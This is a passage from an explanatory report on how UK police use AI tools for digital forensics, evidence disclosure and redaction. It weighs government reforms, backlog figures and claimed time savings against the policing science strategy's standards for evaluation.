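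The law is only part of the reason for the workload. Official guidance also requires police to prepare much of the file early, ready for the court and the defence. Since 2020, the guidance has included a "rebuttable presumption" that certain categories of material are likely to meet the disclosure test. The Home Office found that this presumption accounts for a large part of the redaction burden. Two pilots, one in the South East and one in Merseyside and Cheshire, are testing a simpler approach. Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts, recommended abolishing the presumption, subject to the pilots' results. The government declined to abolish it for now, because officers might then overlook material that could help the defence.

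Most forces now have AI tools for redacting text, and the Home Office is helping them adopt tools for audio and video. These tools speed up redaction, but narrower redaction rules could make some of that work unnecessary.

### Listing and describing unused material

Fraud cases average more than four million documents, according to *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, so describing each one by hand is hardly practical. Software can help with the disclosure schedule in two ways. It can build a "metadata schedule" from details already attached to each file, such as its date, sender and type. This needs no machine learning and is usually reliable, but an entry such as "message, 14 March, 22:06" doesn't describe the message's contents. Alternatively, a language model can read each item and write a description, which is more informative but may be wrong.

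Officers can also list many similar items as a single block, but they must still identify and separately describe any item that might meet the disclosure test. Block listing therefore saves time only after a person or program has found those items.

In a trial at Hertfordshire Constabulary, AI software turned recorded video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into documents including witness statements. In the Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI*, Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird reported that these statements were less readable than the average officer's and that the software sometimes invented content. They tested the first version, and a second is in development. Victims who read their statements before signing them have a chance to correct invented content. The defence normally cannot check a disclosure schedule this way, because it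 sees the description of an item without the item itself.

### What Fisher recommended and the government accepted

Fisher published 45 recommendations in March 2025. Peters & Peters, a law firm that works in this area, reports in *Disclosure in the digital age* that he found the framework of the 1996 Act sound but thought its practical application needed urgent reform. He also rejected giving defendants full access to unfiltered prosecution data, known as the "keys to the warehouse".

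The government responded on 14 July 2026 and dealt with Leveson's proposals on disclosure in the same document. These are the decisions that most affect the use of AI:

| Proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| State that nobody has a duty to review every item by hand | Accepted |
| Use technology to help create schedules | Accepted with changes, starting with pilots |
| Allow metadata schedules | Accepted |
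| Write a protocol on AI for all agencies | Accepted |
| Have an officer certify that the technology was set up and used properly | Replaced with assurance across the organisation |
| Let the defence propose search terms and see the results (Leveson) | Accepted in principle, details undecided |
| Create an "intensive disclosure regime" for the most complex cases | Government to explore a pilot |
| Return material to a defendant without listing it | Rejected |

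The announcement referred to "legislating" to allow AI, but the response commits the government to amending the Code of Practice under the 1996 Act, which doesn't require a new Act. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), a solicitor at Peters & Peters, says the Code has never dealt with whether software can replace a person reading material line by line. Eddison-Cook thinks the change partly brings the rules into line with existing practice.

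The case for reform is strong where there is too much material for anyone to read. If people had to review four million documents, they would not read each one carefully. The Home Office argues that technology can get relevant material to the defence sooner, and says it will not replace legal duties or professional judgement.

Eddison-Cook nevertheless sees the reform as official approval for the prosecution to select material without human review. The government's wording is narrower, but his concern is justified for the messages a tool discards. In the phone example, a person would judge the 10,000 messages the tool returned but not the 40 it missed.

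He asks what a defence team could request if it suspected such a miss, and from whom. To test the tool, the team might need to find out how its developers trained it or what prompt an officer typed, and legal aid firms may lack the money and expertise to do so. In civil cases, lawyers often train a model on documents they have marked as relevant or irrelevant, and use it to rank the rest. The two sides can agree on the method and share the risk, whereas in a criminal case the prosecution normally chooses the tool.

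Police objected to personal certification, and officers may understandably not want to vouch for the inner workings of commercial software. But assurance across an organisation can cover only the tool in general. The search terms, prompt and cut-off that officers choose also affect what the tool misses in a particular case. The defence would learn more from the record of prompts and outputs that the Regulator's specialist group wanted, especially if it also included those settings and the result of a sample check. Fisher's recommendation would have required prosecutors to describe the technology and how they had checked its quality. The government agreed in principle to give more information but has not settled the details.

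Eddison-Cook would add independent technical experts to the system. He considers a statutory regulator, a joint expert for each case and private assurance firms, and finds drawbacks in all three. He welcomes the government's plan to include defence and judicial representatives in a new forum on disclosure technology.

Privacy groups have different objections. When police were trialling Cellebrite's earlier tools, a solicitor at Privacy International asked what would happen to people whose names came up in other people's messages. Liberty accused police of adopting such technology secretly, without debate in Parliament. Police may also search a victim's phone. Amy Pearson, who reported a rape in 2017, told Channel 4 News that Suffolk Police kept her phone for more than four and a half years and wanted her internet and shopping history as well as her messages with the suspect.

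These concerns can conflict with the defence's. A narrow search protects victims and third parties, but it may exclude a message that clears the suspect. Webb and colleagues found that the defence or the CPS sometimes seeks a full copy of a phone even when police would prefer a selective one. AI reduces the time needed to search a full copy, which may make taking one more tempting, but it does not reduce the intrusion.

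### What has happened since July 2026

A new government has since replaced Keir Starmer's. It does not appear to have withdrawn the July commitments, published a revised Code or introduced a bill on AI in disclosure.

The government's main announcements have concerned other subjects. On 12 October it responded to all 180 recommendations in Leveson's review and accepted most of them, at least in principle. The Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) focuses on video hearings and court capacity and does not mention disclosure. The government also said it would drop the proposed limits on jury trials from its Courts and Tribunals Bill.

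On 4 November the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced an independent watchdog for police use of "current and future technologies". It could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using a technology. The government also wants independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The plan centres on facial recognition, and it is unclear whether the watchdog would examine disclosure tools. If it did, testing them only for bias would not show how many relevant messages the tools miss.

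Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November 2026 into how police forces are adopting AI and what governance they need (*New inquiry*, 2026). It will accept written evidence until 3 February 2027.

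## Have the tools cut backlogs, and how does policing's science strategy say they should be judged?

The published figures show no clear fall in the national backlog. They are also rough, because forces count differently and nobody publishes a regular national total.

HMICFRS's figure comes from its 2022 inspection. The next is from the NPCC's *Investing in tech would free up 15 million hours of police time* (2025), in which police chiefs asked the government for about £220 million a year for science and technology. Computer Weekly's *The digital forensics crisis in policing* used freedom of information requests to get numbers from individual forces. The latest national figure is in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (2026).

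| When | Source | Devices | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | HMICFRS | Over 25,000 | Waiting for examination, but not every device in the system |
| May 2025 | NPCC | About 25,000 | "Current backlog", with no definition |
| 2025 | Computer Weekly | Greater Manchester 1,349, City of London 76 | Waiting for analysis in each force, with no national total |
| February 2026 | House of Lords Science and Technology Committee | Over 20,000 | Waiting for analysis |

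The apparent drop in the backlog from 25,000 to 20,000 is probably not real. The Lords committee said the backlog "has not shrunk in years", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog*. ITV News' *Reporting the case is my biggest regret* (2026) describes the number as nearly constant since 2019. Jayne Meir, the NPCC's digital forensics lead, told the committee in December 2025 that the backlog was about the same as in 2022. No later national figure appears to be public.

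Meir saw the flat backlog as some improvement, because police seize more devices each year and each one holds more data. This is plausible, since waits can shorten while the backlog stays the same size. In a steady queue, the average wait is roughly the number of devices waiting divided by the number finished each week. With 20,000 devices waiting, the wait is about 20 weeks if units finish 1,000 a week and 10 weeks if they finish 2,000. National figures for devices finished or for waiting times would be needed to show whether waits have shortened. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told the committee that the government did not know how many delays there were.

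Waiting times are also a fairer way to compare forces. Greater Manchester had 1,349 devices waiting and the City of London had 76, but those totals are hard to compare without knowing how many devices each force receives. None of the City's devices had waited more than a month. In Northern Ireland, 112 had waited over a year, eight of them over two years. Meir said some computers in England and Wales still wait more than 12 months, usually in lower-priority cases.

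Police chiefs had hoped for much more than a stable backlog. Their 2020 digital forensics strategy aimed for a "transformational shift" by 2025, and Meir told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that they had not achieved it. About a third of forces had automated review tools by then, so their waiting times could be compared with those of other forces. The NPCC's performance framework could supply the figures, but the NPCC does not appear to have published such a comparison. The results could also mislead, because a force that can afford the software may also be able to afford more examiners.

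### Why faster review may not shrink the queue

Suppose a forensic unit receives 100 devices a week. It can extract data from 95, and investigators can review the data from 90. The extraction and review backlogs would each grow by five devices a week.

The force then buys software that doubles review capacity to 180 devices a week. Investigators soon clear any devices waiting for review, but after that they can review only the 95 a week that the unit extracts. The extraction queue still grows by five a week, or 260 a year. If the force counts only devices waiting for extraction, the software does not change the published backlog.

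The force could instead persuade officers to submit fewer devices. The table shows the weekly change in each queue after investigators have cleared as much of any earlier review backlog as they can.

| | Waiting for extraction | Waiting for review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| Review capacity doubled | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Ten fewer devices submitted | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Both | −5 | 0 | −5 |

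In this example the backlog shrinks only when the force does both. A real unit's bottleneck might be elsewhere, in which case review software could help a lot. A force should therefore measure each stage before buying a tool for one of them.

Staffing is often part of the problem, and software that summarises messages can't help until someone has unlocked the phone. Computer Weekly found that about half of forces reported vacancies in their digital forensic units. Hertfordshire had 11 vacancies and 23 full-time staff, so about a third of its posts were empty. One examiner in northern England said courts had thrown out a few cases because the digital evidence was not ready, sometimes because nobody had been assigned the work.

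### Where the claims of time saved come from

In the Home Office's best-known example, hash matching cut the time for a 10,000-image case from up to three days to an hour. The top grading speed reported in 2019 was 200 images an hour, so an officer working at that speed would have needed matching to deal with about 98% of the images. The real share may have been lower, because officers can skip through harmless pictures faster than that. But the saving still depends on most of the difficult images being known already, so it would be much smaller for a device full of new ones.

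The government's main example for PoliceAI is a kidnapping case in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours. The announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026), credits the review with an early guilty plea. The software probably saved detectives far less than 797 hours, because they rarely watch everything. They start with the cameras and times that matter and fast-forward through the rest. If they would have watched 50 hours, the software saved them at most 47. The announcement does not name the tool, report what it missed or make clear whether the three hours include an officer checking the results.

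Savings on one task can also look bigger than they are for a whole case. Suppose redaction takes five of the 30 hours an officer spends on a case file. Software that cuts redaction time by 60% would save three hours, or 10% of the total. That would help the investigator but wouldn't shorten the forensic unit's queue.

National estimates of the time saved by AI redaction are projections. In May 2025 the NPCC said text redaction alone could save around 1 million hours. The June 2026 announcement gives the same figure, but per year and for redacting audio and video, if all 43 forces use the software. These may be two separate savings, or one estimate applied first to text and later to audio and video. According to Jones, in *Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI* (2026), the government had already helped 26 forces adopt AI redaction by then. It could therefore have reported the hours those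 forces had saved, but it gave only the projection.

The largest claim is that science and technology could save police up to 15 million hours a year. It starts from a set of projects in the Policing Productivity Review, which the Chief Scientific Adviser's office estimated were saving 347,656 hours a year. The NPCC says the larger figure assumes similar gains in all 43 forces, and the arithmetic matches:

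347,656 × 43 = 14,949,208

This works only if the original total is what an average force could expect to save. Forces vary widely in size, and a project that suits one may do little for another. The total also covers much more than forensics. The same release promotes live facial recognition, video calls with victims and automated paperwork, and does not say how many of the hours would come from examining devices.

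The target for PoliceAI is smaller, but it is unclear whether it is annual or cumulative. Jones said the government intended to free at least 6 million hours "by the end of 2028", equal to 3,000 full-time officers. Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* treats it as an annual figure. Her comparison supports that reading, because it works out at 2,000 hours per officer, about a year's work. Spread over the two and a half years from the launch, 6 million hours would equal only about 1,200 officers. In either case, scattered savings of ten minutes do not put another officer on the street unless managers can reorganise shifts around them.

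### What the science strategy asks for

Paul Taylor, a psychologist, became the first Police Chief Scientific Adviser in 2021. His office assesses technology for forces, funds research and connects police with outside experts. It can advise forces on what to buy but does not buy for them. An independent panel, the Police Science Council, gives scientific advice and scrutinises the adviser's work.

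In 2022 Taylor told Civil Service World that police were not measuring the impact of technology as well as they should. "We have some good news stories," he said, but he wanted a systematic way to demonstrate value. He also wanted police to publish details of trials so that outside researchers could find mistakes.

Both ideas are in the NPCC's *Science and Technology Strategy*, published in May 2023, which divides the work into three parts. In "engage", police explain their needs to researchers and companies, look for new technology and set priorities. In "evolve", they do research, try out ideas and build complete products. In "embed", they buy a product, put it into use and evaluate it. The adviser's website still presented this strategy in March 2026, and no newer version appears to exist.

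Police set national priorities by asking whether a technology is desirable, feasible and viable. A desirable technology fits policing's priorities, would help several organisations and has the support of its intended users. Feasibility covers technical credibility, ethics, bias and whether the technology solves the problem. Viability mostly covers value for money and having the resources to keep the technology running.

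A tool that reviews phone messages could easily look desirable, since almost every force has a backlog, and viable if it replaced hours of reading. It would be harder to show that it solves the problem, because a fast tool could still miss half the relevant messages. The strategy lists "effectiveness" as part of feasibility but does not set a minimum recall or say how to measure it. Its tests also apply to a national investment portfolio, while most forces buy their own software.

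The strategy is more specific about evaluation. It says police should define success at the start, measure a baseline before introducing a technology, and look for unintended effects while introducing it. Evaluation should have its own funding and be part of most programmes. The adviser is to publish evaluations, and policing's response to them, "where possible".

Its main example is a randomised trial by Kent Police of video calls for victims of domestic abuse. The average response time was three minutes for victims assigned an immediate video call and 14 hours 51 minutes for those assigned a scheduled visit. Because assignment was random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. In 2025 the NPCC said the same scheme had cut the average response time from 32 hours to three minutes. The 32 hours may come from a different period or group of victims, but using it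 makes the improvement look about twice as large, so an evaluation needs to define its baseline.

A force could test a forensic tool in much the same way, by assigning new cases at random to officers with or without the tool and comparing the time from seizure to charging decision. A second reviewer, unaware of which group a case was in, could check a sample for missed evidence. This would measure both speed and recall, and show whether the tool shortened the wait for victims and suspects or only moved the backlog to another stage.

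The strategy also commits police to "open science", which means they should publish a research plan before a study begins, make data, materials and findings free to read, and involve the public in setting priorities. Police can't release CAID images or the contents of victims' phones, but they could publish how they tested a tool and how often it was wrong.

The strategy says almost nothing about digital forensics and does not discuss CAID. In one sentence of its deployment chapter, it says the speed of technological change has put pressure on police to adopt forensic tools "at pace". In another chapter, it warns that testing a product properly takes time and effort. It does not explain how a force should balance quick adoption against proper testing when thousands of devices are waiting to be examined.

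### Project Odyssey

The adviser's office has since promoted individual forensic projects in its magazine. Science & Technology in Policing's *Project Odyssey* describes a way to copy only part of a victim's or witness's phone. Gloucestershire Constabulary developed the method after several rape and serious sexual offence cases, and Devon & Cornwall Police has also adopted it.

A trained officer sits with the phone's owner and selects material by date and context, such as the messages from one weekend. The owner reviews the selection before the officer extracts it, and the owner keeps the phone. As the magazine describes it, the process does not require machine learning.

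The process takes an average of three hours, down from months, according to the magazine. Those months were probably mostly waiting, so the project may save little working time on each phone. But it keeps the phone out of the laboratory's queue, which the review software in the queue example could not do. A senior Devon & Cornwall detective said the force now has no queue for victims' and witnesses' devices. The article gives no before-and-after figures, and the force does not use the method on suspects' devices.

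A May 2023 survey covered 108 of the project's 189 deployments. Everyone who answered felt that officers had explained the process clearly and treated them with respect, and 85% said their opinion of Gloucestershire Constabulary had improved. This is good evidence that people liked keeping their phones, but the survey had no comparison group, and the article does not explain how the force chose the 108 or how many of them replied. The survey also could not show whether investigators missed evidence outside the period they selected, which matters for disclosure.

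The article says the project would benefit from an independent evaluation and that police are including its cost in funding bids. It also reports plans for a national rollout. This reverses the order in the strategy, which treats evaluation as part of a project from the outset.

### How PoliceAI and the College compare with the strategy

The College of Policing has acknowledged that the evidence for AI investigation tools is weak. Its *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* (2026) reports that forces' own evaluations were mostly positive, but that "more robust impact evaluation" was needed. Most of these evaluations measured productivity, and a force that has spent money and effort on a tool has a reason to look for benefits.

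The College began its own project in January 2026 with Crest Advisory, a consultancy, and planned to finish in April. Researchers would compare the tools' capabilities and costs, study how forces introduce them, and develop standard measures for later evaluations. In early June the College still said on its page that it had not chosen the forces to study, and it does not appear to have published any results since. Even when finished, the project would not settle whether the tools work, because it is partly meant to design the impact studies that could answer that question.

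PoliceAI launched a few days later with £75 million over three years, part of a £140 million government investment that also pays for live facial recognition. Computer Weekly reported that the Lords committee had wanted to know how much of an earlier £115 million announcement would go to forensics. The June announcement does not give a figure for forensics either. The committee was also unconvinced that the police and courts were well enough equipped to make the best use of AI.

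PoliceAI is to pilot tools in up to ten forces during 2026-27. The tools triage and summarise digital evidence and help with disclosure. Jones promised "high-quality technical assessments" of how well the AI performs, and the government says independent testers will check models for accuracy and bias. If the results include recall on realistic cases, they will fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence.

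The timetable is a concern, however, because the announcement says the pilots will run "before being scaled to all police forces in 2027", as if the results were already known. Jones was slightly more cautious, saying the government would "look to scale" the tools. A trial is useful only if a bad result can stop or change the rollout, and the government has not said what result would justify either.

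Jones also argued that separate checks by each force would be pointless, because most AI products use the same few underlying models. PoliceAI will test those models once for everyone, which should save money and give small forces better testing than they could afford themselves. But two products built on the same model can perform differently if they use different prompts or search different parts of a phone. PoliceAI therefore also needs to test the finished products, and forces still need to check how those products work on local cases.

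Policing has already published accuracy tests of live facial recognition, a controversial technology. The National Physical Laboratory runs the tests, and Jones called this independent testing an example for other uses of AI. AI summaries are harder to test than face matching, but testers can hide known pieces of evidence among 10,000 messages and count how many a summary includes.

PoliceAI's public register, which researchers at Sheffield Hallam University are helping to build, should at least show which tools forces are using. Jones said every force would have to complete it and keep it up to date. The first version was due by the autumn, but PoliceAI does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

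The Home Affairs Committee inquiry will examine whether new technologies are "delivering the intended benefits". Its chair, Dame Karen Bradley, said promised benefits are often harder to achieve than expected and that mistakes can be very expensive. The committee asks for examples of best practice and cost savings, and for evidence on barriers to adoption and the safeguards police need. It does not ask specifically about forensic backlogs or error rates, so witnesses will have to raise them. The deadline for written evidence is about two months before PoliceAI's first year of pilots is due to end.
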